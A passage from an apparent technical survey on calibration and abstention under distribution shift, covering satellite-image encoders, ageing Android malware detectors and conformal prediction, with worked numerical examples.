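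Even a distance-based kernel can only measure distances between features. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), a Gaussian process on top of an ordinary network stayed confident on unfamiliar inputs because the network had given them nearly the same features as familiar ones. The paper's solution limits how much each layer can distort distances, but it has to be part of the encoder's training, so an engineer can't add it to a frozen encoder.

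### Do the features stay too still?

Lehmann and colleagues propose a related explanation for why encoders pretrained on satellite images are more overconfident. They suggest that these encoders have *rigid* representations, meaning that the features change little as the image gets worse, so the classifier does not become less confident.

They measured this with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). Let each row of $X$ contain the features of one clean image, and let the same row of $Y$ contain the features of its damaged version. After subtracting the mean of each column, which gives $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$,

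$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert \tilde{Y}^\top \tilde{X} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \tilde{X}^\top \tilde{X} \rVert_F \, \lVert \tilde{Y}^\top \tilde{Y} \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the images keep the same arrangement relative to one another and close to 0 if the arrangement is lost.

| Measure | Satellite pretraining | Everyday photographs |
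|---|---|---|
| CKA between clean and damaged images | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| CKA at strength 1 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| CKA at strength 5 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between feature movement and confidence | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Share of images with large movement, confidence above 0.9 and a wrong answer | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The first row and the last two compare the groups at a single strength, and all three differences are statistically significant. Encoders with higher CKA also tended to have a larger increase in ECE. This correlation was positive for all 15 combinations of damage and strength, with a median of 0.39, and significant for six of them.

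The evidence is correlational, as the team acknowledges. The two groups of encoders differ in architecture, size and training method as well as in their pretraining images. Encoders for everyday photographs often train on artificially blurred and recoloured pictures, which could explain part of the gap. A lack of cloudy images in pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears under noise and blur. Panopticon is an exception, with a CKA close to the group mean (0.79) but the smallest share of confident errors of all the encoders (0.03).

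The simplest version of the explanation also fails to account for the fall in accuracy, because if the features really stayed the same, the classifier would give the same answers as before. However, CKA is unaffected by any shift that all images share. Suppose cloud adds the same vector to every image's features. Subtracting the column means removes that vector, so CKA is exactly 1. But the classifier's score for "snow" may rise by the same large amount for every image, and it would then label them all "snow" with high confidence. The CKA figures alone don't show whether the features shifted together in this way or barely moved.

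### Abstention when the errors are confident

Overconfidence would matter less if the wrong answers at least had the lowest confidence, because the system could then pass those images to a person. The standard way to test this comes from Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the system accepts an answer and 0 if it abstains, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The acceptance rate $a$ and the *selective risk* $R$, which is the error rate among accepted answers, are

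$$a = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell\, g(x)]}{a}$$

*Selective accuracy* is $1 - R$. Lowering the confidence threshold raises the acceptance rate $a$ from 0 to 1, and plotting $R$ against $a$ gives the *risk curve*. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, the risk was 0.29 with all answers accepted and 0.06 with only the more confident half accepted. If every correct answer had ranked above every wrong one in confidence, the risk would have been zero up to an acceptance rate of 0.71.

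A smaller area under the curve is better. For a classifier with overall error rate $r$, the smallest possible area is approximately $r + (1 - r)\ln(1 - r)$. Subtracting this minimum from the actual area gives the *excess area*, which is zero when confidence orders the predictions perfectly. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the risk is $r$ at every acceptance rate, so the excess area is $-(1 - r)\ln(1 - r)$.

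Abstention fails when the errors are among the most confident answers. If a classifier gets three of ten images wrong and those three have the lowest confidence, the system can accept the other seven without error. If the three have the highest confidence, accepting only the top five gives an error rate of 60%, twice the 30% from accepting everything. Raising the confidence threshold then makes the result worse, because it removes correct answers first.

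Lehmann and colleagues measured the excess area and the selective accuracy at an acceptance rate of 90%. The third column of the table gives their excess areas, and the last two columns are calculated from the mean accuracy.

| Images | Accuracy | Excess area | Excess area with unrelated confidence | Best possible accuracy on the accepted 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
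| Cloud, strength 3 | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Cloud, strength 5 | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

On clean images, the excess area was about a quarter of what it would be if confidence were unrelated to correctness. It grew to about half of that value at cloud strength 3 and 70% at strength 5. These ratios are rough because they use averages over encoders and data sets. Confidence therefore still contained some information about which answers were right, but much less than on clean images.

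The team also reports that the accuracy gain from rejecting the least confident 10% of answers fell to zero, and was negative for a few encoders. This is partly arithmetic, because if 85% of the answers are wrong, rejecting 10% can't raise accuracy above 0.17, however well confidence ranks them. To make the accepted answers reliable, the system would have to reject nearly all of them, and its confidence scores would have to identify the few correct ones.

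A confidence threshold can't do that, because some of the errors are confident. Out of 1,000 damaged images, the encoders pretrained on satellite images gave about 140 wrong answers with a confidence above 0.9, all of which a threshold of 0.9 would accept. This counts only the half of the images whose features moved most, so the total may be higher. A cost-based threshold doesn't help if the confidences are wrong, and neither does one chosen from earlier results. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to use a labelled sample to pick a threshold that keeps the risk below a target with high probability, but that guarantee applies only to new images from the same distribution as the sample.

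### Other signals for abstention

A system can also abstain because an image or its features look unusual, even if the classifier is confident. Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, combined three kinds of signal for mapping burned land, floods and landslides:

- how unusual the location is compared with the pretraining data, for example in elevation and land cover
- how far the image's features are from 64 typical points in the pretraining data
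- how uncertain an ensemble is about the answer

A small decision tree, trained on labelled examples, decided whether to accept each map or abstain. Without abstention, 33% of the maps of burned land, 21% of the flood maps and 53% of the landslide maps fell below the team's quality limit. Abstaining lowered this share among the accepted maps on all three tasks, and combining signals worked better than using a single one, such as the model's uncertainty. Because the tree needs examples of failures, it may miss kinds of failure that its training data don't contain.

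*Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to detect unfamiliar satellite images from a network's internal activations. In one test, the network trains on the western half of a European data set and the detector has to pick out images from the eastern half.

Detecting a problem doesn't determine what probability the classifier should give instead. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) moves a network's prediction gradually towards a cautious default as its features get further from the training data. The method learns how quickly to do this from ordinary validation images, some of which are more unusual than others. It depends on the distance growing when the network fails. If cloud shifts the features of all images together, the distance grows and the method could work even where CKA is high, but it can't work if the features hardly move. Measuring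 this distance on the 16 encoders would be a useful next step.

### How far the results reach

The noise simulated by Lehmann and colleagues is probably much stronger than a working satellite produces. At strength 3, it reduced accuracy by 82%. Faruk, Reza and colleagues (2026) based the simulations in *RSPDBench* on the published specifications of the Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8 satellites. Their mildest noise, comparable to what the Sentinel-2 specification allows, reduced scores by 0.8% on average. Their strongest, at 5% of the mean signal, reduced scores by 10.3% on average and 39% in the worst case. The models and data sets differ, but a gap this large suggests that Lehmann and colleagues' noise results are best treated as a stress test. The cloud results are more relevant to everyday use, since real clouds often hide the ground.

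Real changes in place, season and sensor may affect models differently. In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner tested eight satellite models on such changes, and the models performed about 20% worse than on familiar data. They were about as robust as general image models, and fine-tuning the whole network made little difference. *EarthShift* measured accuracy but not calibration, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning would reduce the overconfidence of the frozen encoders.

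Robustness also depends on the classifier trained on the encoder's features. The satellite study tried only linear and Gaussian-process classifiers, and trained both on clean images. Faruk and colleagues retrained the linear classifiers of seven encoders on a mix of clean and degraded images. On one data set, the performance loss from their strongest noise fell from 15.6% to 3.7%, and the loss from reduced resolution fell from 52% to 20%, while scores on clean images hardly changed. So the frozen features must still have contained much of the information that the original classifiers failed to use correctly. An operator who knows what kind of damage to expect can simulate it and retrain the classifier without changing the encoder. However, nobody has yet measured how well calibrated the retrained classifiers are.

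## Android malware detectors facing new sources and later years

Clouds and new scanners change a classifier's inputs by accident. Malware authors change theirs on purpose, and ordinary apps change too as Android develops, so a malware detector starts to age as soon as its engineers stop training it. For years, published tests gave little sign of this. They reported F1 scores as high as 0.99, where

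$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of malicious apps caught, $FP$ the number of harmless apps flagged and $FN$ the number of malicious apps missed. Harmless apps that the detector doesn't flag don't count.

### Two biases that inflated the scores

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, traced the high scores to two mistakes in how researchers chose their data.

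The first is *temporal bias*, which arises when some training apps are newer than the test apps. Most researchers split their apps at random. Malware comes in families of near-copies, so a random split trains the detector on a variant of almost every family, including families that nobody had seen when the test apps came out.

The second is *spatial bias*, an unrealistic share of malware. Estimates of the share of Android apps that are malicious range from 6% to 19%, but one well-known test used 86%. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and flags 5% of harmless apps. Among 900 malicious and 100 harmless apps, it catches 720 and raises 5 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.89. Among 100 malicious and 900 harmless apps, the same detector catches 80 and raises 45 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.71.

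Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training app is older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, the malicious and harmless apps come from the same dates. Otherwise the detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by a system function that didn't exist when the malware was written.
3. The share of malware in the test matches the real share. (The share in training can differ.)

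They then retested two published detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. DREBIN is a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid models the order in which an app calls system functions.

| Test | F1, DREBIN | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |

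The fair test also changed which detector ranked first. MaMaDroid had the highest published score, but DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features, did best over the two years, with an *area under time* of 0.64. This metric is the average height of the curve of monthly F1 scores. It makes detectors easy to compare but doesn't show the trend. A detector that falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 gets the same 0.6 as one that stays at 0.6 throughout.

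Following the three rules isn't enough to make tests comparable. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two data sets that follow the rules and cover the same years, and all five detectors they tested scored higher on one of them. That data set counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus scanners flagged it, while the other required 4, which lets in malware that is harder to recognise. The two data sets also drew on different app markets and used different kinds of dates for the apps. *TESSERACT* dated apps by their creation date, which attackers can edit. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date the app was published on its market instead. Of the data sets they surveyed, 95% broke three or more of their recommendations.

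### A detector moved to another collection

F1 scores don't show whether a detector's probabilities can be trusted. In *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) combined four deep detectors with six methods: plain training, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, an ensemble of ten networks, and a weighted ensemble. The detectors were DeepDrebin; MultimodalNN, which combines five kinds of features; and DeepDroid and Droidetec, which read long sequences of instructions or function calls.

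The team trained all 24 combinations on the Drebin collection, which dates from before 2013 and contains 5,560 malicious and 42,333 harmless apps. They then tested each combination on apps collected in 2013 and taken from VirusShare, a repository of suspected malware. The table shows the results for DeepDrebin. ECE here compares the predicted probability of malware with the actual share of malware, rather than confidence with accuracy.

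| Method | Accuracy, Drebin | ECE, Drebin | Accuracy, VirusShare | ECE, VirusShare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 99.3% | 0.006 | 64.0% | 0.359 |
| Temperature scaling | 99.3% | 0.007 | 64.0% | 0.363 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.3% | 0.002 | 74.4% | 0.274 |
| Variational inference | 98.9% | 0.012 | 82.7% | 0.210 |
| Ensemble | 99.4% | 0.005 | 61.8% | 0.394 |
| Weighted ensemble | 99.4% | 0.004 | 59.5% | 0.397 |

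The plain detector's ECE on VirusShare almost equals its error rate of 36.0%. This happens when nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, so the detector must have been almost certain of most of its wrong answers.

Temperature scaling changed ECE by no more than 0.004 for any of the four detectors, but it cut DeepDrebin's NLL from 5.52 to 1.65. This is possible because raising the malware probability of a missed app from 0.0001 to 0.02 greatly reduces NLL and hardly affects ECE.

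The ensemble's poor result is more surprising, since ensembles did best on corrupted photographs. Its accuracy was lower than the plain detector's, which explains about two thirds of the difference in ECE. The rest is probably due to the high proportion of malware in the collection. If 97% of apps are malicious, almost any malware probability below 0.97 is too low, so an ensemble that becomes less certain about the malware it catches gets a worse ECE. The ensemble's NLL and Brier score were better than the plain detector's.

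### How much of the fall is label shift

VirusShare is 97% malware and Drebin about 12%, so this test mixes label shift with a change in the apps and breaks the third rule of *TESSERACT*. The two effects can be roughly separated because Li and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on malicious and harmless apps. Together with ordinary accuracy, it implies that the plain detector caught 96% of the malware in Drebin but only 63% in VirusShare, and that it correctly dismissed 99.7% of the harmless apps in Drebin and 92% in VirusShare.

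| Share of malware | Performance on each class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | As on Drebin | 99.3% |
| 97% | As on Drebin | 96.2% |
| 12% | As on VirusShare | 88.7% |
| 97% | As on VirusShare | 64.0% |

The change in the apps matters more than the change in the proportion of malware, but the two together harm the detector's performance far more than either does alone. The detector performs worst on new malware, which makes up nearly all of VirusShare. In an app store with 10% malware, the same detector would misclassify about 11% of apps. If it were just as confident there, its ECE would also be about 0.11, still nearly twenty times its ECE on Drebin.

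Variational inference looks good by the same calculation. It detected 82% of the malware in VirusShare and still classified 92% of the harmless apps correctly, so it didn't detect more malware just by flagging more apps of every kind. Li and colleagues didn't test a correction for the new class frequencies. That correction would have multiplied the odds of malware by about 280.

Variational inference gave much weaker results on the other detectors. For Droidetec it lowered ECE from 0.389 to 0.315, but for MultimodalNN it raised ECE from 0.306 to 0.414 and lowered accuracy from 69% to 58%. The ensemble helped MultimodalNN, Droidetec and DeepDroid at least slightly. On Drebin, all 24 combinations had an ECE of 0.015 or less, so an engineer would have had almost no basis for choosing a method from those results.

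### Measuring calibration when malware is rare

On a realistic mix, harmless apps dominate every average. Li and colleagues therefore tested three variants of the standard measures. *Balanced NLL* computes the loss separately for each class and averages the two results:

$$\text{bNLL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{NLL}_{\text{malicious}} + \text{NLL}_{\text{harmless}}\right)$$

The balanced Brier score likewise gives malicious and harmless apps equal weight. On the Drebin collection, plain DeepDrebin had an NLL of 0.100 and a balanced NLL of 0.329. These figures imply a loss of about 0.63 on malicious apps and 0.03 on harmless ones, a twentyfold difference that the ordinary average doesn't show.

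*Unweighted ECE* gives each of the $S$ bins the same weight, however few apps it contains:

$$\text{uECE} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\bigl|\text{share of malware}(B_s) - \text{mean probability}(B_s)\bigr|$$

If one bin has 990 apps and a gap of 0.002, and another has 10 apps and a gap of 0.30, ECE is 0.005 and unweighted ECE is 0.151. The larger figure draws attention to the doubtful cases, but with only 10 apps, a gap of 0.30 could easily be chance. On Drebin, the ensemble lowered DeepDrebin's ECE from 0.006 to 0.005 and raised its unweighted ECE from 0.104 to 0.160. These changes are hard to interpret without the number of apps in each bin.

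Balanced scores weight the classes equally, which amounts to testing on a population that is half malware. A detector with exactly the right probabilities for a store with 10% malware therefore won't get the best possible balanced score. Reporting the loss for each class separately avoids this problem, as does reporting ordinary NLL on a realistic mix.

### Later apps, and setting aside the doubtful ones

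Li and colleagues also used the 129,728 apps from *TESSERACT*, training the detectors on apps from 2014 and testing them month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016. About 10% of the apps are malicious throughout, so label shift has little effect. Balanced accuracy fell and both balanced scores got worse as the apps got newer. Ensembles improved balanced accuracy for three of the four detectors in the first few months, but the advantage then faded. MultimodalNN with variational inference held up best, but its balanced accuracy was only about 80%.

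The team then discarded predictions whose entropy was above a threshold, as an operator would when sending uncertain apps to an analyst. The remaining predictions were more accurate, and stricter thresholds helped more, especially for DeepDroid and Droidetec. But most detectors' predictions had low entropy for most apps, so many errors stayed below any reasonable threshold. MultimodalNN with variational inference had high accuracy on the remaining apps but much lower balanced accuracy, because its predictions had low entropy for harmless apps and high entropy for the malware it correctly detected, so the threshold removed those detections.

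With temperature scaling, three detectors reached nearly 100% accuracy on VirusShare at the strictest confidence thresholds. Scaling keeps the apps in the same order of confidence, so the apparent improvement comes from accepting fewer of them at the same threshold. A fair comparison would hold the acceptance rate fixed.

Li and colleagues found that deliberate evasion could make the uncertainty estimates useless, whichever method produced them.

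Pendlebury and colleagues compared setting aside apps the detector was unsure about with labelling a few of them. Setting aside 10,283 apps over two years, about one in seven, raised DREBIN's average F1 from 0.58 to 0.72. Labelling only the 709 most uncertain apps and retraining every month raised it to 0.71. For MaMaDroid, setting apps aside lowered F1 from 0.32 to 0.28, while labelling 709 and retraining raised it to 0.46. If analysts have to examine the uncertain apps anyway, their work is clearly more useful when the detector is retrained on their labels.

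### Twelve years of apps

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 for lack of data. Each app has three sets of features: the contents of its files, its behaviour when run in a sandbox, and a graph of which functions call which. The table shows F1 for detectors first trained on apps from 2013. The detectors in the first three rows are never retrained. Chen's method and CADE, which here use features from the files, choose apps for analysts to label each month and then retrain.

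| Detector | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, file features | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Decision trees (LightGBM), file features | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Decision trees, best combination of features | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Chen's method, 50 labels a month | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Chen's method, 400 labels a month | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| CADE, 400 labels a month | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

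Detectors that weren't retrained lost more than half of their F1 within three or four years. The decline was uneven. Scores for 2016–2017 vary by about 30 points around their average, so one year was probably far worse than the other.

The last column is harder to interpret because the share of malware swings from 62% in 2020 to just over 1% in 2024 and 2025. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and flags 5% of harmless apps. Its F1 is 0.91 if 40% of apps are malicious, as in 2013, and 0.32 if 1.3% are. F1 could therefore have fallen sharply even if the detector had not gotten worse. In 2016 and 2017 the share was 44% and 29%, fairly close to 2013, so most of the earlier drop reflects worse detection. The decision trees' c-statistic, which measures ranking ability and doesn't depend on the share of malware, fell from 0.98 in 2014 to 0.82 in 2016–2017 and was 0.84 after that.

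Harmless apps changed more than malware did, particularly in how their functions call one another, so a detector can start raising false alarms even if malware authors do nothing new. Kamol and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on each of the three feature sets and measured how much the classifiers agreed beyond chance. Agreement was 0.77 in 2014 and below zero in 2024. Measuring agreement requires no labels, which makes it attractive as a warning sign, but this kind of score also tends to fall when one class becomes rare.

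Retraining recovered much of the loss, and the first labels helped most. Fifty labels a month raised F1 for 2018–2025 from about 0.36 to 0.62, and increasing that to 400 added another 0.09. The choice of apps to label mattered more than the number. With 400 labels a month, CADE scored lower than the detectors that were never retrained. It selects apps that lie far from the training data, but a separate study found that its errors were concentrated among apps that looked typical.

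Kamol and colleagues also retrained a detector on labelled apps from every year up to 2025, and its F1 reached 0.91. The test apps came from the same years as the training apps, which breaks the first rule of *TESSERACT*. The result shows that one detector can still separate malware from benign apps across those years, but not how well it would do on apps from 2026.

### Retraining doesn't repair the confidence

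*McNdroid* includes no calibration results for its detectors. The closest recent evidence is a separate study of CADE, *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025), which tested whether detectors are least confident when they are wrong. It compared 16 combinations of detector and uncertainty score on apps from 2021 to 2024, with 400 new labels and retraining every month. F1 still fell by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month for every combination.

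Checking the 400 apps with the most uncertain classifications each month would have found between 17% and 31% of that month's errors, compared with about 12% for 400 apps chosen at random. DRMD, the detector with the highest F1, got 13% of its most confident 1% of answers wrong, a higher error rate than across all its answers.

Abstaining on about 400 apps a month lowered the F1 of the accepted answers for 9 of the 16. This can happen even if the rejected answers are often wrong. Suppose a detector catches 60 malicious apps, misses 40 and raises 30 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.63. It then abstains on 55 apps, rejecting 30 correct detections, 20 false alarms and 5 misses. Nearly half of the rejected answers were wrong, but F1 on the rest falls to 0.57 because half of the correct detections were rejected. The overall system may still be better off, since an analyst who examines those 55 apps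 should find all 35 malicious ones. Herzog and colleagues don't count the analyst's work in their score.

Results also depend heavily on the data. With 400 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 was 0.39 on these apps and about 0.92 on the older data set, which counts an app as malware only if 15 scanners agree.

### Late and disputed labels

Recalibration needs recent apps with correct labels, and for malware these requirements conflict. Researchers usually take labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through dozens of antivirus scanners. *ActDroid* (2024) estimates an average of 40 days between an app's release and a report good enough to label it. The scanners' verdicts may still change after that, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that they take about a year to settle.

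If a detector's accuracy at a given confidence falls by one percentage point a month, a temperature fitted on apps from 40 days ago leaves confidence a little over one point too high. A temperature fitted on apps from a year ago, to allow time for their labels to settle, leaves it 12 points too high.

Using early labels is also risky, because scanners are most likely to miss new malware, and the detector may miss it too. Suppose the detector calls 1,000 apps harmless with 0.98 confidence, and 60 of them are malicious, but the scanners have so far recognised only 20. The detector then appears to be right 98% of the time, and so well calibrated, when it is really right 94% of the time. If the detector instead recognises new malware before the scanners do, the early labels count its correct alarms as false, and recalibration lowers its confidence in its most useful detections.

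Scanners disagree about whether some apps are malware. *Maat* (2020) describes a loan calculator app that 14 of 60 scanners considered malicious, so it counts as malware with a threshold of 4 scanners but not with a threshold of 15. *TESSERACT*, Li and colleagues and *McNdroid* all avoid the problem by leaving out apps that only one to three scanners flag. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, put these at about 9% of the apps in their source. A live detector can't leave them out, so a temperature fitted without them comes from a biased sample that lacks many of the hardest cases. Kamol and colleagues found that apps whose labels later changed also tended to make detectors more uncertain, at least in the earlier years, so wrong labels are probably concentrated among the uncertain predictions. *LAMDA* (2025), an earlier benchmark covering 12 years, warns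 that label errors concentrated in certain kinds of apps do more harm in training than those spread evenly.

*ADAPT* (2025) proposes retraining a detector on its own predictions, which avoids the wait for new labels. This can help the detector follow gradual change, but its predictions can't serve as labels for recalibration. A detector always agrees with its own predictions, so temperature scaling against them would push every confidence to 1.

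The labels that analysts produce for retraining aren't suitable either if they cover only the most uncertain apps, so analysts also have to label some apps chosen at random. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that a company can label about 80 apps a day. At that rate, checking 100 random alarms would take just over a day and, like the radiologist's check of 100 scans, would reveal a serious failure. Measuring missed malware takes much longer. If 2% of the apps that a detector calls harmless are malicious, a sample of 100 would contain about two of them. Estimating the rate to within half a percentage point would require labeling about 1,000 apps, which would take two and a half working weeks.

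## Conformal methods in malware, network and radio classifiers

An operator who can't get labels quickly, as with malware, would like a guarantee that holds even if the classifier's probabilities are wrong. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, provides one if deployed cases resemble the calibration cases. It returns a set of labels instead of a single label, and the set contains the true label with a probability that the operator chooses, such as 95%. The fraction of sets that contain the true label is the *coverage*. An attacker has reason to make deployed cases differ from the calibration cases, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

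### A threshold from nine labelled cases

*Split conformal prediction*, the most common version, works on top of a trained classifier. Suppose a network monitor labels each connection "normal", "scan" or "flood", and the operator accepts a miss rate of $\alpha = 0.2$, which means 80% coverage.

1. Run the classifier on $n$ labelled calibration cases and give each the score $s_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i)$. The score is high if the classifier gave the true label a low probability.
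2. Sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat{q}$.
3. For a new input, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - p(y \mid x) \le \hat{q} \,\}$$

For example, nine calibration cases might have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90. Since $\lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.60, and the monitor returns every label with a probability of at least 0.40. A connection with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 gets one label, and one with 0.48, 0.44 and 0.08 gets two. A connection with 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27 gets an empty set, which the operator can treat as a request for human review.

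Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a proof that shows exactly where the method needs old and new data to be alike. The nine calibration cases and the new one must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely. The score of the new case's true label then has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 10, if there are no ties. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the eight smallest of the ten, and the chance of that is 8/10. In general,

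$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. A poor classifier gets a higher threshold and returns larger sets. With too few calibration cases, the sets contain every label. The operator needs at least 19 cases for 95% coverage. With only nine, the threshold would be the tenth score in a sorted list of nine, which doesn't exist.

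If attackers then change their tools, and the true label gets a probability below 0.40 in half of new cases, high ranks become more likely than low ones and coverage drops to 50%. The threshold stays at 0.60 because it is calculated only from old scores.

### Why coverage is only an average

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes coverage as an average over many experiments, each with a new calibration set and a new case. The guarantee therefore doesn't mean that any particular prediction set has an 80% chance of being right. An operator has only one calibration set. If the cases are independent, the true coverage of a threshold from nine cases has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points around its mean of 80%. With 300 cases and a 95% target, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points.

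Coverage can also vary between kinds of cases. Suppose 96% of connections are normal and 4% are attacks. If the prediction sets contain the true label for 97% of normal connections but only 48% of attacks, total coverage is still 95%. An operator can guard against this by computing a separate threshold for each class, which requires enough labelled examples of every class.

Single-label sets matter most in practice because the operator can act on them without review, but their error rate can exceed $\alpha$. Suppose 600 of 1,000 connections get one label and 400 get all three. At 95% coverage, 50 of the 1,000 sets omit the true label. Sets with all three labels always include the true one, so all 50 errors are among the 600 single-label sets, which gives those sets an error rate of 8.3%.

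A program could ignore its input, return all labels 95% of the time and no labels the rest of the time, and have exactly 95% coverage. It would be useless, like the model with an ECE of zero, so a coverage figure means little without the size of the prediction sets.

### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani and colleagues extended the guarantee to covariate shift. Each calibration score counts in proportion to its importance weight $w$ (the new input density divided by the old) instead of equally:

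$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

The new input $x$ also has a share, and the method treats its score as infinite because its true label is unknown. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares add up to $1 - \alpha$.

Suppose the three highest of the nine scores came from encrypted connections, which now make up two thirds of traffic instead of one third. Each of those three cases gets a weight of 2, and each of the other six gets 0.5. For a new encrypted connection, the weights add up to 11, including its own weight of 2. The eight lowest scores have 7/11 = 0.64 of the total weight and all nine have 9/11 = 0.82, so reaching 80% takes all nine and the threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.90. The connection with probabilities of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27 now gets all three labels instead of none. An input with a weight above 2.25 would get every label whatever its probabilities,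 because the nine calibration cases together would have less than 80% of the total weight.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA aerofoils, where the prediction is an interval instead of a set of labels. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal intervals covered an average of 90.2% of true values on similar data over 5,000 random splits, and 82.2% after an artificial shift in two of the five inputs. Weighting raised the average on shifted data to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from split to split because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size.

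The team created that shift, so it knew the weights exactly. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that coverage is correct only if the shift really is covariate shift and the density ratio is known or well approximated. Label shift requires different weights, a method that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits to Podkopaev and Ramdas in 2021. The operator has to know which kind of shift has occurred, and often can't determine this from unlabelled inputs.

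### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a second repair in 2021 that requires no assumption about the shift but needs a steady supply of labels. After each prediction, the operator finds out whether the set contained the true label. Let $m_t$ be 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The method replaces the fixed $\alpha$ with a working value $\alpha_t$ and updates it:

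$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t)$$

With a target miss rate of 0.05 and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so 19 successes cancel one miss. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the method returns every label, and if it rises above one, the method returns none.

Adding up the updates over $T$ predictions gives

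$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The working value can never go far below zero or above one, so the last term shrinks as $T$ grows. In the example, the miss rate over 10,000 predictions must lie between about 4.0% and 5.1% however the data change, even if an opponent picks every input.

However, the guarantee covers only the average over the period, so the 500 or so misses could include a long run during a single attack, before the sets have grown enough. The update also needs the true label soon after each prediction. A spam filter may get it within minutes when a user reports a message, but malware labels arrive so late that the threshold would reflect earlier attacks.

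### Rejecting predictions about Windows programs

Malware researchers mostly use conformal scores to decide which predictions to reject. *Transcend*, a system from 2017, introduced this idea as *conformal evaluation*, and Barbero and colleagues developed cheaper versions in its successor, *Transcendent*. The classifier first predicts a class. The evaluator then compares the new file's score $s$ with the scores $S$ of calibration files from that class and computes a *p-value*, the share of them that were at least as unusual:

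$$p = \frac{|\{\, s_i \in S : s_i \ge s \,\}|}{|S|}$$

If the classifier labels a file as malware and 40 of 1,000 malicious calibration files score at least as high as that file, the p-value is 0.04. With a rejection threshold of, for example, 0.10, the system would reject the prediction because its p-value is below the threshold.

This procedure doesn't guarantee that any particular share of the accepted predictions is correct. For exchangeable data, a threshold of 0.10 rejects about 10% of the files that truly belong to a class, but the share of accepted predictions that are correct depends on how unusual the wrong ones look. If the score is just one minus the predicted probability, files within a predicted class stay in the same order as when ranked by probability. Conformal evaluation then amounts to a separate confidence threshold for each class, and a confidently wrong prediction is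 still accepted.

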